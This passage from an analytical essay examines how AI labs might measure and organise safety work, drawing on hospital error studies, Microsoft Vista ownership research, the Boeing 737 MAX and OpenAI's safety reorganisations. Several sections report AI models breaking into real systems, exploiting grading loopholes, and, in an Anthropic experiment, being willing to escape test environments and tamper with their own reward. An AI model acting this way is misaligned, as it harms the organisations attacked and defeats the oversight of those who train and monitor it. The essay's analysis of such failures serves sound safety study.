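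All these counts depend on both how many errors people make and what fraction they find. If a team makes *N* errors and catches a fraction *c* of them, it records *Nc*. A team that makes 100 errors and catches 20% of them records 20, while a team that makes 50 and catches 80% records 40. The second team looks twice as bad, although it makes half as many errors.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

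*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital drug errors, compared eight units in two hospitals. Edmondson surveyed staff about their leaders and how well they worked together, expecting the better-run units to have fewer errors. Instead, units with better leadership and closer working relationships tended to have higher recorded error rates.

A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed staff. In some units people discussed mistakes openly, while in others they expected blame and kept quiet. Edmondson concluded that the recorded rates partly reflected how willing staff were to report errors. That willingness depends on what she later studied as psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors without being punished.

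The study covered eight units, too few to rule out other explanations, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. It therefore does not show that the better-led units made fewer errors, or that a high count is a good sign, since a unit may record many errors because it makes many. Independently checking a random sample of cases can help distinguish frequent errors from frequent reporting. If staff reports rise while the error rate in the sample stays flat or falls, staff are probably reporting a larger share of errors.

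### Do safety-climate scores predict injuries?

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking staff how their managers treat safety, instead of relying on them to report errors. Researchers have tested the resulting safety-climate scores mainly against injuries. A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues found that, of the personal and workplace factors examined, a work group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries.

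Even a real association can leave much unexplained. If climate scores and injury rates had a correlation of −0.3, for example, climate would statistically account for only 9% of the variation in injury rates. Climate scores could then be useful for comparing a hundred factories but a poor guide to whether a particular factory is safe.

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than climate predicted injuries. This may be because people who have just seen a colleague hurt conclude that their managers do not care about safety. The researchers also found that some questionnaires included material that did not belong in a measure of climate, which inflated the correlations. Climate scores predicted injuries less well when injuries were counted over a longer period. Among the parts of climate,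 the most robust predictor of injuries was whether staff thought management was committed to safety.

A safety culture survey is better evidence when researchers carry it out first and count the injuries afterwards, because earlier incidents can affect the answers. Randall and colleagues did not use this order in their study of children's hospitals. At an AI lab, staff might give reassuring answers simply because nothing has gone badly wrong yet. After a serious incident, the scores would probably fall even if the lab had responded by becoming safer.

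### Grading AI companies from outside

Outsiders can seldom use these measures to compare AI labs, because the labs hold the records. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade the labs in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition of which was published in July. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. The evidence came from company documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

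Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains that suited their expertise. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought most important. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
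|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, and one sentence in the report gives it a C+. The gap between the top three and the bottom three is much too large to dismiss this way.

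The main objection is that reviewers must rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute largely concedes this. It cannot verify company claims independently, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

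EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, made a similar objection to an older ranking, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI's GPT-4 received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made the model.

Like Edmondson, the reviewers also had to interpret an absence of reports. Some found too little evidence to assess governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. That could mean that staff had nothing to complain about, that they were afraid to complain, or that no journalist had asked. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

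The index missed some failures because nobody had found them yet. A Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. In one case, the reviewers' comments were more useful than the grades. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. In July, the month the index came out, an internal-only research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment, among the best grades in that domain, did not reveal this weakness.

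Scores for companies also differ from scores for models, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions readers not to treat the index as a certificate of how safely a model performs. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan tests models directly. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in these tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to get a good score 0.8% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. These tests do not depend on what a company says about itself, but they cover only the finished model, so they cannot show whether a good result came from careful engineering or luck, or what nearly went wrong during training.

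### Anthropic's review of its training environments

A lab can examine its own training far more closely than outsiders can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the task environments it uses for reinforcement learning. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also traced its accidental grading of the chain of thought to several misconfigurations in a system that had become messy over time.

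In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying system while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using in training. Some contained loopholes that let a model score well without doing the task, and others had impossible tasks or were misconfigured. Anthropic put the flagged environments back into use only after they had been fixed.

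It is hard to say whether 10% is high without comparable figures from other labs, or from Anthropic a year earlier. A lab that never looked for faulty environments would have found none. Similarly, Anthropic reported in April that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but it also said that its monitoring had improved, which may have uncovered some errors it would previously have missed.

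The figure also counts environments rather than the training done in them, so it is not directly comparable with the 8% of Mythos Preview training episodes in which the grader received the chain of thought. A fault in an environment that supplies a thousandth of the training is probably less serious than one in an environment that supplies a tenth. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. The monitors missed other faults altogether. If the review caught only half the faulty environments and raised no false alarms, the true share would be above 20% rather than the reported 10%.

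Some evidence suggests that these faults matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that faulty environments can make a model behave much worse. However, it used a higher concentration of them than usual, so it does not show how much harm the usual mixture does or how much the April clean-up prevented.

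The clean-up also concentrated on training, but the break-ins happened during evaluations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, and for the rest it generally used automated tools to review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Even by measuring faults in its training environments perfectly, the company would not have discovered that an outside firm's exercises were connected to the internet.

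### Indicators a lab could use

Useful indicators would have to cover the whole organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine how a lab makes safety decisions, protects its systems and uses models internally, as well as testing the models it sells. The auditors would see confidential material, such as training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the failures of 2026 support their case for looking beyond released products.

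They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far an auditor relied on the company's word. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

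The indicators below combine this approach with the errors that labs have disclosed. They are meant to separate how many errors a lab makes from how many it catches and corrects.

| Indicator | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training done in environments with confirmed faults | How many errors the lab makes | It falls if reviewers search less carefully |
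| Share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers find | How many errors the lab catches | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Share of dismissed warnings that were correct | How well staff judge warnings | A second reviewer may share the first one's wrong assumption |
| Time from an error to its discovery, and who discovered it | How long latent conditions survive | It leaves out errors that nobody has found |
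| Share of faults that return after a fix | How well the lab corrects errors | The lab may classify a returning fault as a new one |
| Share of training, evaluation and internal-use transcripts that monitors read | Where nobody is looking | A monitor can read a transcript and misunderstand it |
| Confidential staff surveys and interviews | Whether people feel able to raise concerns | Recent incidents affect the answers |

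Several of these measures would have been informative in 2026. Rechecking dismissed warnings might have caught the faulty environments that Anthropic's reviewers let through, and perhaps OpenAI's decision in June to let an evaluation continue after an alert. Anthropic found the January break-in while collecting transcripts to share with METR, not through routine monitoring. Redwood Research counted at least two independent incidents in which Anthropic exposed a model's chain of thought during training, which suggests that fixing one cause had not solved the general problem.

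Planted faults are especially useful because they let a lab estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss. Suppose a lab plants 40 faults in copies of its environments, and reviewers find 30 of them along with 60 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers catch about 75%, so there were about 80 real faults and about 20 remain. The estimate is rough because only 40 faults were planted. The true catch rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%, which would leave between 10 and 40 real faults. Even so, this range is more informative than the number of faults found alone.

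Some indicators need updating much more often than others. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks on systems that change daily. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it when those assumptions stop being true. After a lab rebuilds its training system, as Anthropic did in April, its old estimate of how many faults reviewers catch may no longer apply.

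## How team structure affects errors

Some parts of an organisation make more errors than others, or catch fewer, even when their engineers are equally good. One possible reason is how the organisation divides the work, who is responsible for each task, and who reports to whom.

Information can get lost when work passes from one team to another. People who build a system know things about it that they never write down because those things seem obvious to them. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built its hacking exercises left an internet connection open for months.

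Ownership can also be unclear. If many people can change a component but nobody is responsible for it, each can assume somebody else has checked it. Redwood Research suspected that something like this was why Anthropic's graders received the model's chain of thought.

A checker may also depend on the people whose work she checks. If she reports to the manager responsible for a launch, she has a reason to accept doubtful results. Even if she is honest, she may miss a fault because she learned what to look for from the engineers who introduced it.

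### Who edited Windows Vista

Some of the best evidence on handoffs and ownership comes from Microsoft. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce systems that copy their own communication structures. Software engineers often repeated this idea but had little data to test it. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which parts of the Windows Vista operating system would fail, using little more than records of who had edited each part. Several thousand engineers worked on Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code compiled into 3,404 files called binaries.

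The researchers used eight measures, which they explained with an imaginary company of 100 people, where 32 engineers have made 250 edits to one binary. Three of the measures are simple counts of the engineers who edited the binary and still work there, the engineers who edited it but have since left, and the total edits.

The other five measures describe ownership. A binary's owner is the lowest-ranking manager whose staff made more than three-quarters of the edits. In the example, the owner is a manager two levels below the heads of division, whose staff made 190 of the 250 edits. One measure is the owner's level in the hierarchy, since a higher-ranking owner would probably know less about the code. The others are the share of the division that works for the owner (7 people out of 30), the share of edits made within that division (80%), the share of the binary's editors who report to the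 owner (5 out of 32), and the number of divisions that made more than a tenth of the edits (two). The binary looks well owned when measured by edits but not when measured by people, since 27 engineers outside the owner's team made the other 60 edits.

Nagappan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a random two-thirds of Vista's binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. They counted a binary as failure-prone if its failures in the first six months after release exceeded a statistical threshold. On average, 87% of the binaries the model flagged were failure-prone (precision), and it flagged 84% of all failure-prone binaries (recall). They then compared models based on different kinds of evidence across all of Vista.

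| Evidence used to predict failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Code coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

For every 1,000 failure-prone binaries, the organisational model would identify about 840 and wrongly flag about 134 others. The model based on code churn would identify almost as many, 799, but wrongly flag 218. Predictions based on the number of bugs found before release were much less accurate, perhaps because nobody had examined some of the binaries closely.

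The comparison slightly overstates the importance of organisational structure, because one of the eight organisational measures, the number of edits, is also one of the three measures of churn and has little to do with who reports to whom. Difficult or important code may also attract more engineers, in which case the crowding is partly a result of the difficulty. The results are therefore a good reason to test crowded components more thoroughly, but they do not show that reassigning engineers would have prevented failures. The data also come from a single product, and the researchers estimated that their method needs a group of at least 30 engineers and three levels of management, which many AI research teams do not have.

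Vista also shows how little experience can pass from one version of a product to the next. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that Vista inherited from an earlier version of Windows. Of these, only two had worked on the same binary in Windows Server 2003, and 14 had never contributed code to a released version of Windows. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other, so 31 engineers make 465 pairs, compared with 45 in a group of ten.

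Physical distance seems to matter less. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, compared Windows Vista components built at one site with those built at several. The difference in failures was negligible, and it shrank further when they controlled for the number of developers. Two teams in one building with different managers may therefore cause more errors than one team split between two cities, although nobody has tested this directly.

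### Does every component need an owner?

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied code ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). Components with many minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes, had more faults before release and more failures afterwards. Components in which one person had made a large share of the changes had fewer. Many of the minor contributors worked mainly on another component that depended on the one they changed. They knew what they needed from it but were less likely to know what else their change might break. The researchers recommended that experienced owners review such changes with particular care, which a company can arrange without reorganising its teams.

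The pattern is less consistent outside Microsoft. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found it in the Firefox browser and in Eclipse, a programming tool, as well as in Vista, but its strength varied with how each project was developed. Matthieu Foucault and colleagues repeated the analysis on other open-source projects and got results weak enough to cast doubt on the general rule. Open-source projects depend on outsiders who make a few changes each, so a minor contributor there may be quite different from one at Microsoft.

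Some evidence also suggests that ownership can be too concentrated. *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (Rahman and Devanbu, 2011) examined the lines of code that programmers later had to fix, rather than whole files or components. Those lines were more likely than other code to have been written by a single developer. A developer's experience with the file also mattered more than their general experience. These findings are compatible with Microsoft's, because a component can have a clear owner and still have several people read each change. In an AI lab, a training environment might have one named owner who is responsible for faults and a reviewer from another group who reads every change to the grader.

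### Checks that fail together

Three checks that each miss 10% of errors let through only 0.1% if they fail independently, but reviewers in the same organisation often make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose that three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and that 5% of each reviewer's misses have one cause in common, such as a false statement in a document they all rely on. All three reviewers then miss 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, of errors because of that shared cause. The remaining misses are independent, so another 0.095 × 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.09%, of errors also get past all three. The total is about 0.59%, nearly six times the 0.1% that would get through if all misses were independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter they use for the shared fraction.

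| Share of each check's misses with a common cause | Errors that pass three checks | Errors that pass four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding another check of the same kind after an accident helps little when the checks share a common cause of failure. With a shared fraction of 5%, a fourth such check reduces the errors that get through only from 0.59% to 0.51%, and further checks of that kind cannot bring the figure below 0.5%. A fourth check that did not share the common cause would reduce it to about 0.06%. Keeping three checks and halving the shared fraction would reduce it to 0.34%.

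Nobody knows what fraction of their misses the checks at an AI lab have in common, but a lab could estimate it by giving every check the same planted faults. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of 1,000 planted faults should miss about ten of the same faults. If they miss 40 of the same faults, they share a weakness.

Different people checking the same work can still miss the same errors. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Reviewers who share a manager, a deadline and a set of documents have further reasons to miss the same things.

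### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed a total of 346 people. In each case, a false reading from a single sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In 2016, late in the aircraft's development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail about four times as far as in the original design.

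The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, does not have enough specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. At Boeing, under an arrangement that began in 2009, these employees reported to company managers, whereas their predecessors had dealt more directly with the FAA. An engineer might therefore have to tell the person who decided her pay that an aircraft was not ready.

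The US House transportation committee's final report, published in 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but that the FAA never heard of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

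Information also got lost between teams. An international panel of regulators and other experts reported in 2019 that the certification documents Boeing sent to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. FAA staff saw it in pieces, which made it hard to recognise how much it had changed.

It can make sense for companies to check their own work. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than an outside inspector could, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so formal independence is not always enough. But the Boeing employees who had the 2012 test result had less reason to pass it on than an employee of the regulator would have had.

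Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in 2024 that the new arrangement gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. However, managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide who loses work in a downturn. Funding can make a whole department dependent in the same way. Investigators of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programme they were meant to check.

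### A separate safety team or embedded specialists

AI labs must choose where to put the people who work on safety. In one design, they form a separate team with its own head, its own budget and the power to veto a training run or a release. In the other, they work inside the research teams and report to research managers.

A reviewer on a separate team can deliver bad news without harming her own prospects. She is less likely to share the researchers' assumptions, and because she sees the work of many groups, she may notice that several have made the same mistake. The main drawback is that a separate team often learns about a project late, from documents others wrote. Researchers who see the team as an obstacle may tell it less, or check their own work less carefully because they expect the team to check it. A veto is also hard to use just before a launch, when the company has already spent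 the money and told its customers.

An embedded specialist can look at a grader before training starts, when fixing it may take an hour and avoid wasting a whole run. She hears about problems in conversation long before anyone writes a report. But she shares the team's deadline, wants the project to succeed, and is friends with the researchers she would have to disappoint. If every team has its own specialist, hazards that arise from two teams' combined work may also go unnoticed.

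Suppose researchers miss 10% of their own errors. An embedded specialist is generally good at finding errors, but she thinks like the researchers, so she misses half of the ones they missed, and 5% of all errors get through. An outsider knows less and misses 40% of all errors, but he misses them independently of the researchers, so only 4% get through. A less knowledgeable checker can therefore be more useful than a better one who tends to miss the same errors as the team, though with slightly different numbers the specialist would let fewer through. If the lab employs both, and the outsider's misses are also independent of the specialist's, 2% get through.

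This suggests putting specialists in the research teams, but having a separate department decide their pay and promotion and a small outside team review the most dangerous work. This arrangement costs more, and specialists with two managers may receive conflicting instructions. There is little direct evidence on how well any of these designs works in AI research, because labs reorganise often and rarely publish the results.

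### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more publicly than most labs. In 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Later that year it set up the Preparedness team to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Preparedness was closer than Superalignment to an independent checker, although the company's leaders kept the final decision on releases.

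OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained by that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had left as a critic of the company, thought the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Whatever the reasons, losing nearly half of a specialised group would damage its knowledge.

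OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, it disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Early in 2026 it also closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven members elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls this team the successor to Superalignment, but according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its job was to promote the company's stated mission. Closing a group that promotes a mission does not remove a check on a model in the way that closing a group of testers would, though news reports often list all these closures together as lost safety teams.

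The changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team are more directly relevant to who checks what. OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that several teams shared the work by then. OpenAI had also put governance under a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. In a single anonymous account, a former employee told Obsolete that it had been hard to know what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them, which suggests that ownership was unclear.

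Board oversight became more independent over the same period, though it still depends on what staff notice and report. The board's Safety and Security Committee originally included chief executive Sam Altman and several of the company's technical leaders, so some members were judging their own projects. Altman left in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

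In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Chen told staff that safety work should be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

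*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that Chen's memo also mentioned that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them in much shorter cycles. The faster pace strengthens both sides of the argument. A separate team that sees only the finished model has less time to examine it, which is a reason to involve safety staff earlier. But research managers in a hurry also have more reason to accept weak evidence, and a disagreement about delaying a model now goes first to someone responsible for both research and safety.

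The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July, as part of what the company called streamlining. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the newspaper had described much the same arrangement, so the two accounts differ mainly over whether a team still exists. Dividing the work by subject lets specialists in biology or hacking assess the risks in their own field. Somebody then has to combine their assessments, because an AI agent that can hack, hide its actions and improve its own code may be more dangerous than any one specialist's report would suggest. That job now seems to fall to Jain, who also runs the rest of the safety teams.

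Frequent changes of leadership make the job harder because whoever takes over may not know why a predecessor made a particular decision. The Vista researchers counted departed engineers for the same reason. OpenAI's Preparedness team had at least three heads in less than three years. The latest, Dylan Scandinaro, arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and had moved to work on self-improving AI by August, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group, left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

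None of this shows that the latest structure is worse than the one it replaced. OpenAI's staff misjudged the June alert about its agents before the July reorganisation, so the older structure did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. By August, with safety reporting to research, the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. But its leaders were under intense public scrutiny at the time, so the pause does not show whether they would delay a model on the safety team's advice before anything had gone wrong.

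## How pay, promotion and competition affect care

Whether a lab delays a model depends partly on what its researchers and managers gain by finishing early. A manager can easily count the experiments a researcher ran last month, or notice that her model came out before a rival's. It is much harder to see how carefully she checked a grader that turned out to be fine. Economists call this a multitask incentive problem. When an employer rewards the measurable part of a job, people put less effort into the rest.

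### A model of speed and care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled the problem mathematically. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure, and preferred a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

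In a simplified version of their model, an engineer chooses how much effort to put into speed, *s*, and into care, *c*. Her effort costs her

½(*s*² + *c*²) + γ*sc*

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The term with γ, a number between 0 and 1, means that working faster makes care harder, because both use the same time and attention. She gains α from each unit of speed and β from each unit of care, in pay, promotion or her colleagues' respect.

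She does best when one more unit of either kind of effort would cost her exactly what she gains from it, so α = *s* + γ*c* and β = *c* + γ*s*. Solving these two equations gives

*c* = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²) and *s* = (α − γβ)/(1 − γ²)

Here are the results when γ is 0.5 and β is 1.

| Reward for speed (α) | Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

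Raising the reward for speed by half doubles the employee's speed and halves her care. Doubling the reward eliminates her care, even though she would still gain as much from each unit of it as before. A manager who tracked only speed would consider the bonus a success and miss the loss of care.

Nobody has measured γ for AI researchers, and it need not be positive. Automated tests, for example, can help an engineer work faster and catch more errors. If most of the work were like that, γ would be negative and a reward for speed would increase care.

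### Remedies, and what the model leaves out

One remedy is to reward speed less. In the example, cutting α by 0.5 raises care by 0.33 but lowers speed by 0.67, so the company has to accept some delay. Suppose an engineer on a flat salary likes both finishing things and doing them properly, so α and β are both 1. If the company can measure speed perfectly but can't measure care at all, then by Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula the best bonus for speed is the value of a unit of speed minus γ times the value of a unit of care. With γ at 0.5, the best bonus is zero if a unit of care is worth twice as much to the company as a unit of speed. They used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work.

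Another remedy is to measure care better. Suppose a lab pays 2 for each unit of care it notices but notices only half, so that β is 1. If planted faults let the lab notice three-quarters, β rises to 1.5 and, with α at 1.5, the engineer's care rises from 0.33 to 1. A noisy measure is less useful because it makes her pay depend on luck, and the lab has to compensate her for the risk. For a task that doesn't compete with others, the best reward is the value of the effort divided by 1 + *rk*σ², where *r* is how much she dislikes risk, *k* is how quickly extra effort becomes harder, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If *r* and *k* are both 1, a variance of 3 cuts the best reward to a quarter of what the effort is worth.

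A company can also assign development and checking to different people. An engineer who only checks other people's work does not have to divide her effort between speed and care, so she supplies *c* = β = 1 however much the company pays its developers to hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a company should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and offer strong rewards only in the first. This is a reason to have separate reviewers even if they are no more independent-minded than the researchers. However, researchers cannot hand some kinds of care to somebody else, such as care in designing an experiment. Developers on large bonuses for speed may also leave their reviewers more errors to find.

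Rules can influence staff in some of the same ways as rewards. When Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026, nobody could gain by adding another that month, which probably made it easier for staff to spend the time on repairs.

The simple model leaves out a lot, especially professional pride and the fear of hurting someone. Holmstrom and Milgrom allowed for people making some effort on a fixed wage, for reasons other than money. But this version can include pride and fear only as a fixed part of β, whereas in practice an employer's rewards may change them. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli day-care centres start fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. A lab that fined researchers for faulty graders might likewise end up with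 more faulty graders.

The model also assumes that engineers know how much care they are taking. The staff who believed Anthropic's hacking exercises had no internet connection were misinformed, so a bonus for care would have helped only if it had led someone to test the connection.

### Piece rates and injuries

Piece rates pay workers for each item they produce, so they reward speed almost exclusively. Bender, Green and Heywood (2012), in *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury*, used surveys of 34,044 European workers from 2000 and 2005. They found that 14.4% of workers on piece rates reported being injured by their work, compared with 7.5% of the others. Much of that gap could arise because piece-rate jobs are more often manual, repetitive and in factories. After the researchers controlled for hazards, job characteristics and effort, a gap of about five percentage points remained.

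The surveys questioned different people each time, so Bender and colleagues could not tell whether piece rates made people take risks or attracted people who already took them. The surveys also missed anyone whose injuries had ended their working life, which may have made the gap look smaller than it was. Artz and Heywood (2015), in *Performance Pay and Workplace Injury*, dealt with part of the problem by following the same American workers over time. The risk of injury rose substantially when manual workers moved to piece rates and bonuses, even when they stayed with the same employer. A naturally reckless worker would have been reckless before the change too, so this is much better evidence that the pay itself matters. However, some employers may have changed the work at the same time as the pay.

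Bender and colleagues cite a 1984 study that found significantly higher accident rates among Swedish loggers under piece rates than after they moved to hourly pay.

A pay scheme that harms workers' health may still benefit the employer financially. *Performance Pay and Work-Related Health Problems* (DeVaro and Heywood, 2017) found that British workplaces with individual performance pay had more bone, muscle and joint problems among their staff. These problems seemed to reduce product quality and profits, but performance pay improved financial results overall. Richard Freeman and Morris Kleiner found the reverse at an American shoe manufacturer, which produced less after it abandoned piece rates but made more money. So companies will only sometimes have a financial reason to change a harmful scheme.

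AI researchers differ from these workers in ways that make the comparison uncertain. A logger who hurries may lose his own leg, which gives him a strong reason to be careful, while a careless AI researcher mostly harms other people. But labs do not pay researchers by the experiment. Bender and colleagues found no similar pattern of injuries for profit-sharing or for bonuses that depend on a manager's judgement, which are closer to how technology companies pay.

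### Truck drivers' pay and crashes

Trucking is a better comparison in one respect, because most people who die in crashes with large trucks are in other vehicles. Almost all long-distance truckload companies in the United States pay drivers by the mile or by the load. A driver who waits three hours at a warehouse may therefore try to make up the lost income by driving faster or longer.

A US government study of 967 truck crashes found that 22.9% of the trucks were going too fast for the conditions, 13% had tired drivers and 9.2% had drivers under work-related pressure. These figures do not show that pay caused the crashes, because investigators recorded only which factors were present at the time. They also held the car driver mainly responsible in 56% of crashes between trucks and cars.

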